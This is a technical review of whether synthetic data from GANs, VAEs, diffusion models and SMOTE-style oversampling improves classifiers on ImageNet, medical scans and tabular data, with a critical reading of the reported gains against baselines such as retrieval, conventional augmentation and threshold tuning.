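For VQ-VAE-2, Ravuri and Vinyals also measured how much of the drop in accuracy came from decoding. They encoded and decoded the real training images, then trained on the reconstructions, which gave 69.9% accuracy. Decoding the codes of real images therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and using newly sampled codes lowered it by another 15. DeVries and Taylor found the reverse, that the new codes were useful and the decoder was the problem.

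CAS measures how well synthetic images replace real ones, so a generator that had merely memorised its training set would get a perfect result, even though its images would add nothing in augmentation. When Ravuri and Vinyals added GAN images to the full real training set, the share of photographs with the right label among the classifier's top five guesses rose from 93.0% by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This gain came from some of the cleanest and least varied images, even though they had been the worst replacements for real ones. All the other synthetic sets lowered accuracy. One explanation is that the real images already supply the variety, so added images mainly need to be correct.

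### Diffusion models on ImageNet

Diffusion models closed most of the gap in CAS. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Imagen, a text-to-image model pretrained on a large general collection, on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained only on the generated images scored 69.2%, compared with 73.1% for one trained on real images. Fine-tuning seems to matter, since two earlier projects cited by Azizi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning and found no improvement on the standard ImageNet test.

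They then added the synthetic images to the real training set. The table below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 for different augmentation factors $k$ and two sizes of synthetic image. They trained this classifier with a better recipe than the one they used for CAS, so its real-only baseline is higher.

| $k$ | 256 × 256 pixels | 1024 × 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real only) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
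| 2 | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 73.7% |

One synthetic image per real image ($k = 1$) worked best, and from $k = 5$ onwards augmentation reduced accuracy. This matches the U-shaped error curve that Shidani and colleagues later derived. Azizi and colleagues describe the benefit as significant up to a factor of 4 or 5, but at $k = 4$ the gain for the smaller images was only 0.13 points, less than the uncertainty in the baseline. They suspect that bias in the generator causes the decline. With tiny images of 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising up to $k = 10$. They suggest that each tiny image contains less information, which leaves more for synthetic images to add.

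These are real improvements on a benchmark where researchers had spent a decade tuning classifiers. But Imagen was trained on a huge number of images from outside ImageNet, unlike the classifier trained only on real ImageNet images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from generating images or from the extra data.

### Retrieving real images instead

One way to separate these explanations is to search the generator's pretraining data for useful real images instead of generating new ones. *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* (Burg, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) found that adapting a diffusion model to the target data worked better than simply prompting it, but that a nearest-neighbour search of the model's pretraining images worked better still. According to a later summary in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues,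 2024), retrieval worked better when real data were scarce, and the two methods performed equally well on the full ImageNet training set.

Geng and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images that they could search. For each of five classification tasks, they generated one set of images from captions that mentioned the class names and retrieved another from LAION-2B by caption or embedding similarity. They filtered both sets the same way and fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on each.

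Retrieved images matched or beat synthetic ones on all five tasks. Synthetic images had looked most promising for identifying aircraft models, where 139,000 of them raised CLIP's accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%. The same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Generating more images helped, but it took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding synthetic images to the full retrieved set made the classifier worse. On three of the other tasks, training on synthetic images made CLIP less accurate at classifying images directly from the class names.

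CLIP had been trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images weren't new to it either. They helped by concentrating the training on relevant examples. Earlier studies had compared synthetic images chosen for a task with real images that weren't, which gave the synthetic images an unfair advantage.

To find out what was wrong with the synthetic images, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved real images and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images had the right content but also the generator's typical flaws, such as blurred edges. For aircraft, even light treatment lowered accuracy. But heavily treated real images were still better for training than fully synthetic ones, so flawed rendering was only part of the problem. The synthetic images did show aircraft, but they got details wrong that the task required. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, and the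 generated versions often had a different arrangement.

Retrieval also has limits, because it requires access to the pretraining data, which may be private or secret, and that data must contain relevant images. Geng and colleagues mention a medical study in which a diffusion model adapted to real scans beat retrieval from LAION. Their own experiments cover only early versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time.

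### Synthetic examples of the unfamiliar

*VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), uses synthetic points that should belong to no known class, whereas augmentation usually needs a synthetic example to belong to one. The aim was to correct a common fault in image systems, which label unfamiliar objects with great confidence. For instance, a driving system trained on cars and pedestrians might confidently give a moose one of those labels.

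The method fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each known class $k$, with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared across classes. It then draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian, without using a decoder, and keeps only the least likely one. This point lies at the edge of the class, where an unfamiliar object might appear.

Training then adds a loss that separates the outliers $v$ from real examples $x$. It uses the energy of a point, which is low when the classifier gives at least one class a high score $f_k$. Leaving out a learned weight for each class, the energy and the loss are

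$$E(v) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(v)},$$

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\phi(E(v)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\phi(E(x)))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a small neural network. Minimising $L$ makes $\phi(E)$ high for outliers and low for real examples, so the system can use it afterwards to flag unfamiliar objects.

Du and colleagues trained an object detector on 20 kinds of object and tested it on images without any of them. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar objects. At that threshold, it still mistook 47.5% of unfamiliar objects for familiar ones, a clear improvement on 56.9% for the best earlier method. It was also no worse at detecting the familiar kinds.

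The VOS paper also compared sources of outliers by AUROC. Images from a GAN gave 83.7%, about the same as the best earlier method, which used no outliers. Plain Gaussian noise in the embedding space gave 86.0%, VOS gave 88.7%, and real images of other objects gave 90.2%. Random noise therefore accounted for nearly half of VOS's improvement over the earlier method, and choosing points at the edge of each class accounted for the rest. Adding noise to the embeddings of real objects gave only 68.0%, presumably because many of those points still looked like the original object.

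### Which classifiers gained

The same generator can help a classifier much less when that classifier already does well with real data alone. In a test with one real image per Omniglot character, Antoniou and colleagues added DAGAN images to a crude classifier that compares pixels, and its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 60.5%. Matching Networks, a method designed to learn from few examples, rose only from 96.9% to 97.4%. The pattern is weaker in Azizi and colleagues' study. At $k = 2$, ResNet-50 gained 1.8 points on a baseline of 76.4%, while the stronger ResNet-RS-152 gained 0.3 points on a baseline of 82.8%.

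Outside data also explain much of latent augmentation's record on natural images. DAGAN learned from other characters, the Delta-encoder from other classes and Imagen from a vast general collection of images. Kua and Song found that without outside data, conventional augmentation could match most of the largest gains. A generator trained on outside data should be compared with other ways of using those data, and on photographs retrieval has usually been at least as good as generation.

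The strongest evidence for latent augmentation in these studies comes from the Delta-encoder with one real image per class. Schwartz and colleagues compared it with Prototypical Networks, which also learn from other classes, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With one real image per bird species, the Delta-encoder scored 82.2% and Prototypical Networks 71.9%. With five, the scores were 92.6% and 92.4%. On a set of scenes, the Delta-encoder led by 7 points with one real image and trailed by about 2 with five.

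## Did it help in medical imaging?

Latent augmentation seems well suited to medical scans, because they are private, need specialists to label them and may show rare diseases. Most published studies report a gain of a few percentage points. The gain tends to shrink when researchers carefully tune the classifier trained only on real scans, and many test sets are too small to measure what remains reliably.

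### Liver lesions

In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to recognise three kinds of liver lesion on CT scans. Their dataset contained 182 lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas (benign tumours of the blood vessels). Metastases are malignant but can look much like haemangiomas.

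The researchers split the lesions into three groups, keeping each patient's lesions together, and tested the classifier on each group after training on the other two. That left about 120 lesions for training, too few to train a GAN, so they first used conventional augmentation, making up to 480 copies of each lesion by rotating, flipping, shifting and rescaling it. They trained the classifier on more and more of these copies until its accuracy stopped rising, at about 5,000 images. They then trained a separate GAN for each type of lesion on this enlarged set, and added 3,000 GAN images to the classifier's training data. Some of the variety in the GAN images therefore came from hand-picked transformations.

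Accuracy was 57% with no augmentation, 78.6% with conventional augmentation, and 85.7% with both conventional augmentation and GAN images. Conventional augmentation accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The accuracy figures are also the average sensitivity, the share of each lesion type that the classifier recognised. Average specificity rose from 88.4% to 92.4% with the GAN images. Specificity is the share of lesions not of a given type that the classifier correctly excluded from that type.

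The GAN images raised the number of correctly classified lesions from 143 to 156, and eight of the 13 extra lesions were metastases. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN for Improved Liver Lesion Classification*, a shorter account of the same experiment, Frid-Adar, Klang and colleagues (2018) call the gain significant but report no statistical test. A standard paired test would support that claim only if there were fewer than about 45 lesions that one classifier got right and the other got wrong, and they do not report this number. They also chose the amount of synthetic data, 3,000 images, from six options using the same accuracy they report, which probably overstates the gain. Longer training is unlikely to explain the improvement, since adding up to 15,000 conventionally augmented images had not helped.

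Two radiologists classified a mixture of real and synthetic lesions. One was right about 78% of the time on both kinds, and the other 69% of the time. This suggests that most synthetic lesions were labeled correctly, though it does not measure how varied they were.

Frid-Adar and colleagues also tried a class-conditional GAN, in which one network generates all three lesion types and takes the desired type as an input. Its discriminator predicts each lesion's type as well as whether it is real. Sharing one network between classes had improved image quality in earlier work on photographs, but here accuracy reached only 81.3%, which is five more lesions classified correctly than with conventional augmentation alone.

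### Mammograms

A mammogram is mostly normal tissue, so a generator does not need to produce the whole image. *Conditional Infilling GANs for Data Augmentation in Mammogram Classification* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) trained a GAN to fill a blanked-out part of a real image patch with either a malignant lesion or non-malignant tissue. The GAN then added a malignant lesion to each non-malignant patch and removed the lesion from each malignant one. These changes were deliberate, whereas image-translation models sometimes add or remove tumours by accident.

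Wu and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.882 without augmentation, 0.887 with conventional augmentation and 0.896 with GAN images as well. They tested on a tenth of a collection of 10,480 images and found the GAN's gain of 0.009 significant at the 5% level. Their significance test accounts for chance in which cases ended up in the test set, but not for chance in training, which can also change the AUROC. They report only one result for each method.

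Only 17.5% of the real images were malignant, and the synthetic patches also made the two classes equal in size. Some of the gain may come from this balance, which simpler methods can provide too.

### Sampling where the data lie

Frid-Adar and colleagues drew their latent codes at random from a fixed distribution. Chadebec, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues showed in *Data Augmentation in High Dimensional Low Sample Size Setting* (2021) that this method can work badly in a VAE trained on few examples. They trained a VAE on 180 small pictures of discs and rings, in roughly equal numbers. The codes near the centre of the latent space all belonged to rings, so sampling from the prior produced too many rings. Codes that fell between those of real pictures often decoded to a blurred mixture of the two shapes.

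Their solution was a "geometry-aware" VAE, which learns where in the latent space it has data. Let $c_i$ be the code of training example $i$. The model also learns a matrix $L_i$ for each example, and combines them into

$$G^{-1}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i L_i^{\top} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - c_i\|^2}{T^2}\right) + \lambda I,$$

where $T$ sets how far the influence of each code reaches and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix $G(z)$ defines a distance that varies from place to place. A step through an empty region counts as long, so the shortest path between two codes bends to stay close to other real codes.

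Chadebec and colleagues generate an example by drawing $z$ from a bounded region with probability density proportional to $\sqrt{\det G^{-1}(z)}$, instead of drawing it from the prior. This density is high near real codes and low far from them. If the latent space has two dimensions and every $L_i$ is the identity matrix, the density is proportional to the sum of the exponentials plus $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a point at an isolated code has about 900 times the density of a point $3T$ away.

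They compared sampling near the data with sampling from the prior of the same VAE on five small sets of ordinary images, adding 1,000 synthetic images per class. Sampling near the data was more accurate on all five sets. On 150 photographs of cats, dogs and horses, for instance, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 42.1% for the prior. The advantage over conventional augmentation was much smaller, at 3.2 points on a set of digits with unequal classes and one point or less on the other four sets.

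Chadebec and colleagues then trained two classifiers to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition using brain MRI scans. They used either 100 real training scans, half from each group, or 453. They took one classifier's design from earlier work and found the other's by trying 100 designs. They tested both on 200 people from ADNI, the project that supplied the training scans, and on 505 people from AIBL, an Australian study. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, over 20 training runs. The augmented sets contain 10,000 synthetic scans.

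| Classifier | Real scans | ADNI, real only | ADNI, augmented | AIBL, real only | AIBL, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 66.3% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| Earlier design | 453 | 77.7% | 86.3% | 78.4% | 85.1% |
| Tuned design | 100 | 75.5% | 78.0% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| Tuned design | 453 | 85.5% | 86.7% | 81.9% | 84.3% |

On ADNI, tuning the classifier helped about as much as adding synthetic scans to the untuned one. After tuning, augmentation added 2.5 percentage points with 100 real scans (about five people in a test set of 200) and 1.2 points with 453 (two or three people). Averaging over 20 runs removes most of the random variation from training the classifier, but not the variation from the choice of test subjects or the fitting of the VAEs, which were the same in every run.

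The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Chadebec and colleagues chose the tuned design using all 453 training scans, which gave the 100-scan baseline help that a researcher with only 100 scans would lack. But they did not tune the VAE in the same way.

The gain of 6.3 points on AIBL is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in a different study population. It came from better recognition of Alzheimer's patients, with sensitivity rising from 68.6% to 81.7%. AIBL had only 76 such patients, so the rise amounts to about ten more patients correctly identified.

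The MRI experiments also lack a comparison with conventional augmentation. Each classifier made a fixed number of passes through its training set, so adding 10,000 scans to a set of 100 gave it about 100 times as many training steps. As in Kua and Song's experiments on photographs, the extra steps may explain part of the gain.

### Null results on skin lesions

*GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2021) began as an attempt to get the most out of GAN augmentation for detecting melanoma. In early experiments, gains appeared at random, so the researchers decided to test whether the method worked at all.

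Bissoto and colleagues also reviewed 18 published studies of GAN augmentation in medicine. Most reported gains, including the liver and mammogram studies and an earlier skin-lesion study of their own. They noticed four recurring problems. Some researchers chose settings using the test set, which is a form of leakage, and some tuned the augmented model more carefully than the baseline. Some trained the baseline without the best current methods, such as strong conventional augmentation, and some ignored how much results varied between runs. Bissoto and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred, so we can't tell how much of the published gains these problems explain.

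For their own tests they used 14,805 real images and four GANs. They varied the amount of synthetic data up to one synthetic image per real one, and tried several rules for choosing which images to add. Every classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, used conventional augmentation, and averaged its predictions over 50 altered copies of each test image. They ran every configuration ten times and evaluated it on five test sets of 839 to 3,863 images.

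Three of the test sets, like the training set, contained dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument). On these sets, no GAN reliably improved the classifier, and adding more synthetic images tended to make it worse. The other two sets contained ordinary clinical photographs. Most configurations helped on one of them, but the results on the other were more like those on the dermoscopic sets.

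Augmentation might matter more when real images are scarcer, and Bissoto and colleagues also trained classifiers on as little as a sixteenth of the 14,805 real images, or about 925. Synthetic images still did not help on the dermoscopic sets, although some combinations helped on clinical photographs. The null result is striking because the GAN had been trained on all 14,805 images, far more than the classifier. These experiments cover only one classifier design and no diffusion models.

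### The published record since 2020

Later reviews found similar weaknesses. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) covered 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025, about three quarters of which used GANs. Adding synthetic images to real ones gave median relative gains of 4.3% in accuracy and 4.0% in AUROC. A gain of 4.3% would take a classifier from 80% accuracy to about 83.4%. Training on synthetic images alone usually gave worse results than training on real ones.

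More than 80% of the studies did not fully report both sample size and variation, so Folguera-Profitós and colleagues could not pool the results in a meta-analysis. They judged only 38% of the studies to be at low risk of bias. The true typical gain may well be smaller than the median, since researchers are less likely to publish null results.

The medians are also calculated against training on the original images, and the review treats conventionally augmented data as a separate category. The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured gain. In the liver study, accuracy with GAN images was 50% higher than with the original images alone, but only 9% higher than with conventional augmentation.

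Small test sets remain common. *Synthetic data augmentation for CT-based emphysema subtype classification* (2026) compares VAEs and GANs with conventional methods on 168 image patches from 39 patients, and acknowledges that the small sample limits its statistical power. Patches from one patient share anatomy and usually a scanner, so these carry less information than 168 patches from different patients would.

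### How the gain depends on the amount of real data

In *GAN Augmentation*, Bowles, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured this directly by discarding part of their real data. Their task was segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure in an image, in this case the fluid around the brain in CT scans and white-matter lesions in MRI scans. The GAN generated each image together with its outline and learned only from the real data available to the segmentation network.

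The table gives the Dice score, which is 100 when the network's outline matches an expert's exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. The augmented sets contain one synthetic patch for every two real ones ($k = 1.5$). The CT results are averages over 8 runs and the MRI results over 14.

| Share of real data used | CT, real only | CT, augmented | MRI, real only | MRI, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
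| 100% | 88.9 | 89.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 86.0 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| 10% | 76.9 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 57.2 |

With a tenth of the MRI data, or about five patients' scans, augmentation added 5 points. With all the MRI data, augmentation slightly lowered the score, and adding one synthetic patch per real patch ($k = 2$) lowered it by 1.2 points. Using half of the MRI scans instead of a tenth added 9.2 points without any synthetic images, much more than the largest gain from augmentation.

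The gain may shrink again when real data become very scarce. Bowles and colleagues saw signs of this on the CT scans, probably because the GAN had too little to learn from. When they trained a GAN on five MRI scans, each generated image closely resembled a real one, though often with lesions added, removed or reshaped. With 50 scans, many of the generated images had no close match in the training set.

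Part of the shrinking gain is a ceiling effect. Chadebec and colleagues found that their VAE added more than 9 points of accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 real images per class. With 500 per class it added only 1.1 points, from 97.7% to 98.8%, but this removed nearly half of the remaining errors. In their MRI results, the gain did not always shrink with more real data. For the untuned classifier on ADNI, it was slightly larger with 453 real scans than with 100.

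Bowles and colleagues also compared the GAN with simple rotation on the CT scans. With a tenth of the data, the GAN alone raised the Dice score from 75.1 to 76.3, rotation alone to 76.9, and the two together to 78.4. They suggest that the methods complement each other because a GAN fills gaps between the training examples but cannot go beyond them, whereas rotation can produce positions that the data lack. *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy* (2025) also reports that combining conventional and generative augmentation gave the best improvements.

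### New hospitals and under-represented patients

A classifier can do well at the hospital that supplied its training data and poorly elsewhere, and its accuracy can differ between groups of patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used diffusion models to address both problems.

They trained the diffusion model on labelled images, plus unlabelled ones where available. They gave it the diagnosis as an input and, in some versions, also the hospital or a characteristic such as the patient's sex. This let them generate equal numbers of images for each hospital or sex while keeping each diagnosis as common as in the real data. They then trained the classifier on a mixture of real and generated images.

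One test used microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contained breast cancer cells. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which can make a classifier less accurate. On images from a hospital not used in training, the best version of the method had 48.5% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than a classifier without augmentation. But it was only 3.2% better than a classifier with colour augmentation, which randomly alters the colours of the training images. Someone who knows that the stains differ can therefore get most of the benefit without a generator. The test set contained 85,054 image patches, but they all came from one hospital, so the test gives little evidence of how much the gain would vary between hospitals.

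Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 chest X-rays from one collection and tested on 17,723 from another. They used no images from the second collection to train either the generator or the classifier. With augmentation, the average AUROC rose by a relative 5.2%, and the gap in AUROC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. So augmentation can help even when the real training set is very large, if the test images differ from it. Bissoto and colleagues' gain on one set of clinical photographs fits this explanation, but their null results on the other set show that the benefit is not dependable.

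The largest gains were in dermatology. Ktena and colleagues limited one sex to at most 100 training examples, then measured sensitivity to three types of skin cancer. Sensitivity rose by 27.3% in relative terms on patients like those in the training set and by 63.5% on a set of 6,639 Australian images. However, they had trained the generator partly on unlabelled images from the Australian collection. The competing methods used pretraining, conventional augmentation, oversampling or a different loss, but did not learn from those images. As with Imagen on ImageNet, the extra data may account for some of the gain.

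Ktena and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, which shows how much the results vary between training runs but not how much they would vary across other hospitals or countries. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that discouraging classifiers from relying on demographic features narrowed the gaps between groups on familiar data, but that this fairness did not carry over to data from elsewhere. That paper did not test synthetic images, but its finding is a reason for caution about new settings. Ktena and colleagues also warn that a generator may be unable to produce some combinations of diagnosis and patient group, and that a biased one could worsen existing inequalities.

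## Does it beat simple oversampling on tabular data?

On tabular data, deep generators have seldom beaten simple oversampling by more than the noise in the results. Practitioners with too few fraud cases or sick patients have long used simple oversampling, which copies the rare rows or interpolates between them. Most of the experiments add rows only to the rarer class, to balance it against the common one. With a strong classifier, changing the decision threshold usually works at least as well as balancing.

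### Interpolating between rows

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced the best-known of these methods, *SMOTE* (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). For each row of the rare, or minority, class, SMOTE finds the nearest other rows of that class, usually five, picks one, and adds a new row at a random point on the line between the two. This is the interpolation described earlier, but in the table's own columns instead of a latent space.

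Suppose two patients with a rare disease have an age and blood pressure of (40, 130) and (50, 150). With an interpolation weight of $\lambda = 0.3$, the synthetic patient is

$$(40, 130) + 0.3 \times \big[(50, 150) - (40, 130)\big] = (43, 136),$$

and gets the label "disease". There is no network to train.

Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE with plain duplication on mammography data. Decision trees trained on many duplicates grew much larger than those trained on SMOTE rows and recognised fewer minority cases. A tree can isolate a copied point in a tiny region, while SMOTE's interpolated points force it to draw a broader region.

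The line between two sick patients may pass through a region where most patients are healthy, and a synthetic patient placed there would be wrongly labeled sick. Categories are also a problem, because no value lies 30% of the way from "married" to "divorced". A variant called SMOTE-NC handles tables with both numerical and categorical columns.

### How CTGAN and TVAE handle mixed columns

In *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) adapted both main families of generator to tables, with a GAN called CTGAN and a VAE called TVAE.

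Numeric columns often have several peaks. Weekly working hours, for instance, might cluster around 20 and 40, and a generator that assumed a single bell curve would generate too many people who work 30. CTGAN first fits a mixture of Gaussians to each numeric column, then replaces each value with the peak it belongs to and its offset from that peak's centre. So 43 hours becomes "second peak, slightly above the centre". Each value in a categorical column becomes a string of 0s with a single 1 marking its category.

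Rare categories need a different remedy, because a network that sees random rows hardly ever practises on them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *TAEGAN*, describe CTGAN's solution step by step. At each training step, the procedure picks a categorical column at random and then picks a value $v$ from that column with probability

$$P(v) = \frac{\log(f(v) + 1)}{\sum_u \log(f(u) + 1)},$$

where $f(v)$ is the number of rows with that value. It then draws a real row that has the value, and tells the generator which value to produce. If a column contains 990 "no" and 10 "yes", "yes" makes up 1% of the rows but about 26% of the draws from that column. When the trained generator produces a full table, it returns to the original frequencies. The network gets more practice on the ten "yes" rows this way, but no new information about what other "yes" rows look like.

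TVAE encodes the columns in the same way and trains a VAE on them with an adapted loss. To balance classes, researchers usually train either model with the class label as an input so they can generate only minority rows.

### Deep generators against duplication and SMOTE

Camino, State and Hammerschmidt (2020), in *Minority Class Oversampling for Tabular Data with Deep Generative Models*, ran more than 160,000 experiments on three data sets: card transactions, very few of which are fraudulent; Adult, a census table used to predict income; and a table of credit-card clients who may default. They used XGBoost as the classifier, a strong method that combines many small decision trees.

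They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (another name for sensitivity). F1 is high only when both are high. In the table below, each oversampling method follows some undersampling, the random removal of majority rows.

| Method | Card fraud | Adult | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.814 | 0.716 | 0.457 |
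| Undersampling only | 0.813 | 0.731 | 0.534 |
| With duplication | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.538 |
| With SMOTE | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.535 |
| With the best deep generator | 0.822 | 0.734 | 0.536 |

On Adult and credit default, nearly all of the improvement came from discarding rows. The deep generators then added at most 0.003, much less than the variation between test folds. SMOTE did best on card fraud and duplication did best on credit default, although Camino and colleagues write in their abstract that the deep generators tend to beat SMOTE. The comparison is also biased towards the generators, because the bottom row shows the best of up to 27 combinations of model and sampling method, chosen by test score.

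SMOTE-NC lowered F1 on Adult to 0.642. Ordinary SMOTE did not lower F1, although it treats the zeros and ones that encode a category as numbers and can produce fractional values, such as 0.3 for "divorced".

One of the sampling methods generated complete rows and discarded those of the wrong class. On the card fraud data, no generator had produced enough fraudulent rows after 10,000 attempts. Anyone who wants synthetic examples of a very rare class therefore has to train the generator on that class alone or make it accept a class label.

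Manousakas and Aydöre (2023), in *On the Usefulness of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, repeated the comparison with AutoGluon, which automatically trains and combines several kinds of model. They also tested GReaT, which converts each row into a sentence and fine-tunes a small pretrained language model on the sentences. The table shows their results after balancing three data sets: Adult, a marketing data set of 954 customers who might leave (churn), and a medical data set called sick.

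| Data set and measure | Real only | SMOTE | CTGAN | TVAE | GReaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, F1 | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Adult, AUROC | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.908 |
| Churn, F1 | 0.779 | 0.808 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Churn, AUROC | 0.934 | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Sick, F1 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| Sick, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

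TVAE's gain of 0.010 in F1 on Adult is about the size of the standard error. On churn, SMOTE raised F1 by 0.029 but lowered AUROC by 0.017, so the classifier got worse at ranking customers by risk although its yes-or-no predictions improved. CTGAN and TVAE lowered F1 by about 0.06 on the sick data set, perhaps because they had so few minority rows to learn from. Its minority class is the rarest, with about 290 rows out of 3,772. On a fourth data set, already nearly balanced, no method changed the scores much.

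Manousakas and Aydöre also tried augmentation without balancing, doubling the training set with synthetic rows of every class. They trained both the generator and the classifier with 10%, 50% or 100% of the real data and found no consistent gain at any size, and the same was true for predicting house prices. On images, augmentation tended to help most when data were scarce, but a tenth of the churn training set is only about 76 rows, which is very little for training a GAN. They tuned the classifiers separately for each condition but used fixed settings for the generators, so better-tuned generators might have done somewhat better.

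*Evaluating the Utility of GAN Generated Synthetic Tabular Data for Class Balancing* (Chereddy and Bolla, 2023) reports a more favourable result. The dataset had about 382,000 vehicle-insurance records, and 16.4% of the customers wanted a policy. The classifier trained on GAN-balanced data had the highest recall, at 0.84. But AUROC was 0.88 with every balancing method and without balancing, and the decision thresholds differed between models. The GAN seems to have moved the classifier to another point on the same trade-off between missed customers and false alarms, which is possible without synthetic data.

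### Moving the threshold instead

Most classifiers output a probability, which software turns into a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 2% of transactions are fraudulent. A transaction with 15 times the usual risk has a 30% probability of fraud, so the software still labels it honest. Adding synthetic frauds to the training data raises the predicted probabilities, so more transactions cross 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would also catch this transaction, without any new data.

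In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) tested both remedies on 73 data sets with seven classifiers. They compared duplication, SMOTE and three SMOTE variants. They left out 48 data sets on which CatBoost, a tree-based method like XGBoost, already had an AUROC above 0.99. The table gives the average F1 for a simple neural network and the two strongest classifiers.

| Classifier | No balancing, threshold 0.5 | Duplication, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | No balancing, tuned threshold |
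|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.188 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

With a fixed threshold, balancing looks very effective, even for CatBoost. Tuning the threshold on separate validation data gives the strong classifiers the same improvement without retraining them. SMOTE was also hardly better than duplication for these classifiers.

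CatBoost without balancing had the best average AUROC, a metric that does not depend on a threshold, at 0.889. SMOTE changed it to 0.887. SMOTE improved CatBoost's predictions on minority rows but worsened them on majority rows and overall, as measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. By contrast, SMOTE improved the simple neural network's F1 more than a tuned threshold could, though the network remained well behind CatBoost. Elor and Averbuch-Elor could not explain why weak classifiers benefit from SMOTE this way.

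These results appear to contradict a large literature in favour of SMOTE, which by then had more than 100 variants. Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that earlier studies had mostly used weak classifiers or a fixed threshold. Some had also chosen SMOTE's settings by their results on the test data. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor did the same, all four SMOTE-type methods beat the baseline for every classifier, but the advantage disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost when they chose the settings on validation data. They still recommend balancing when the threshold is fixed, when only a weak classifier is available, or when good settings are already known from experience with similar data. They did not test deep generators.

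### Damage to predicted probabilities

A doctor may need to know a patient's risk as well as whether it exceeds a threshold. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. Balancing the classes disrupts calibration by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Let $\pi$ be the true share of positive cases and $p$ the true risk for a particular patient. By Bayes' rule, the patient's odds of disease are the overall odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's features. Balancing sets the overall odds to 1 and leaves that factor alone, provided the added rows resemble real ones. The model therefore learns a risk $\hat{p}$ that satisfies

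$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1 - \hat{p}} = \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

If 1% of patients have the disease and oversampling balances the classes, a patient with an average risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of 50%. The ranking of patients by risk doesn't change, so the error doesn't affect AUROC.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this error in logistic regression models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their training set had 2,695 women, of whom 518 had a malignant tumour. Here the formula multiplies the odds by 4.2, so a true risk of 10% becomes 32%. On the logarithmic scale that they used, this is an overestimate of 1.44. They measured overestimates of 1.32 to 1.50 after undersampling, duplication or SMOTE, and almost none without balancing.

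AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model. Without balancing and with a threshold of 0.5, the models found only about 30% of malignant tumours. Balancing raised this to around 70%, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. Both also caused more false alarms. But a clinic that used a balanced model to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have done worse than one that referred nobody, once unnecessary referrals were weighed against missed cancers.

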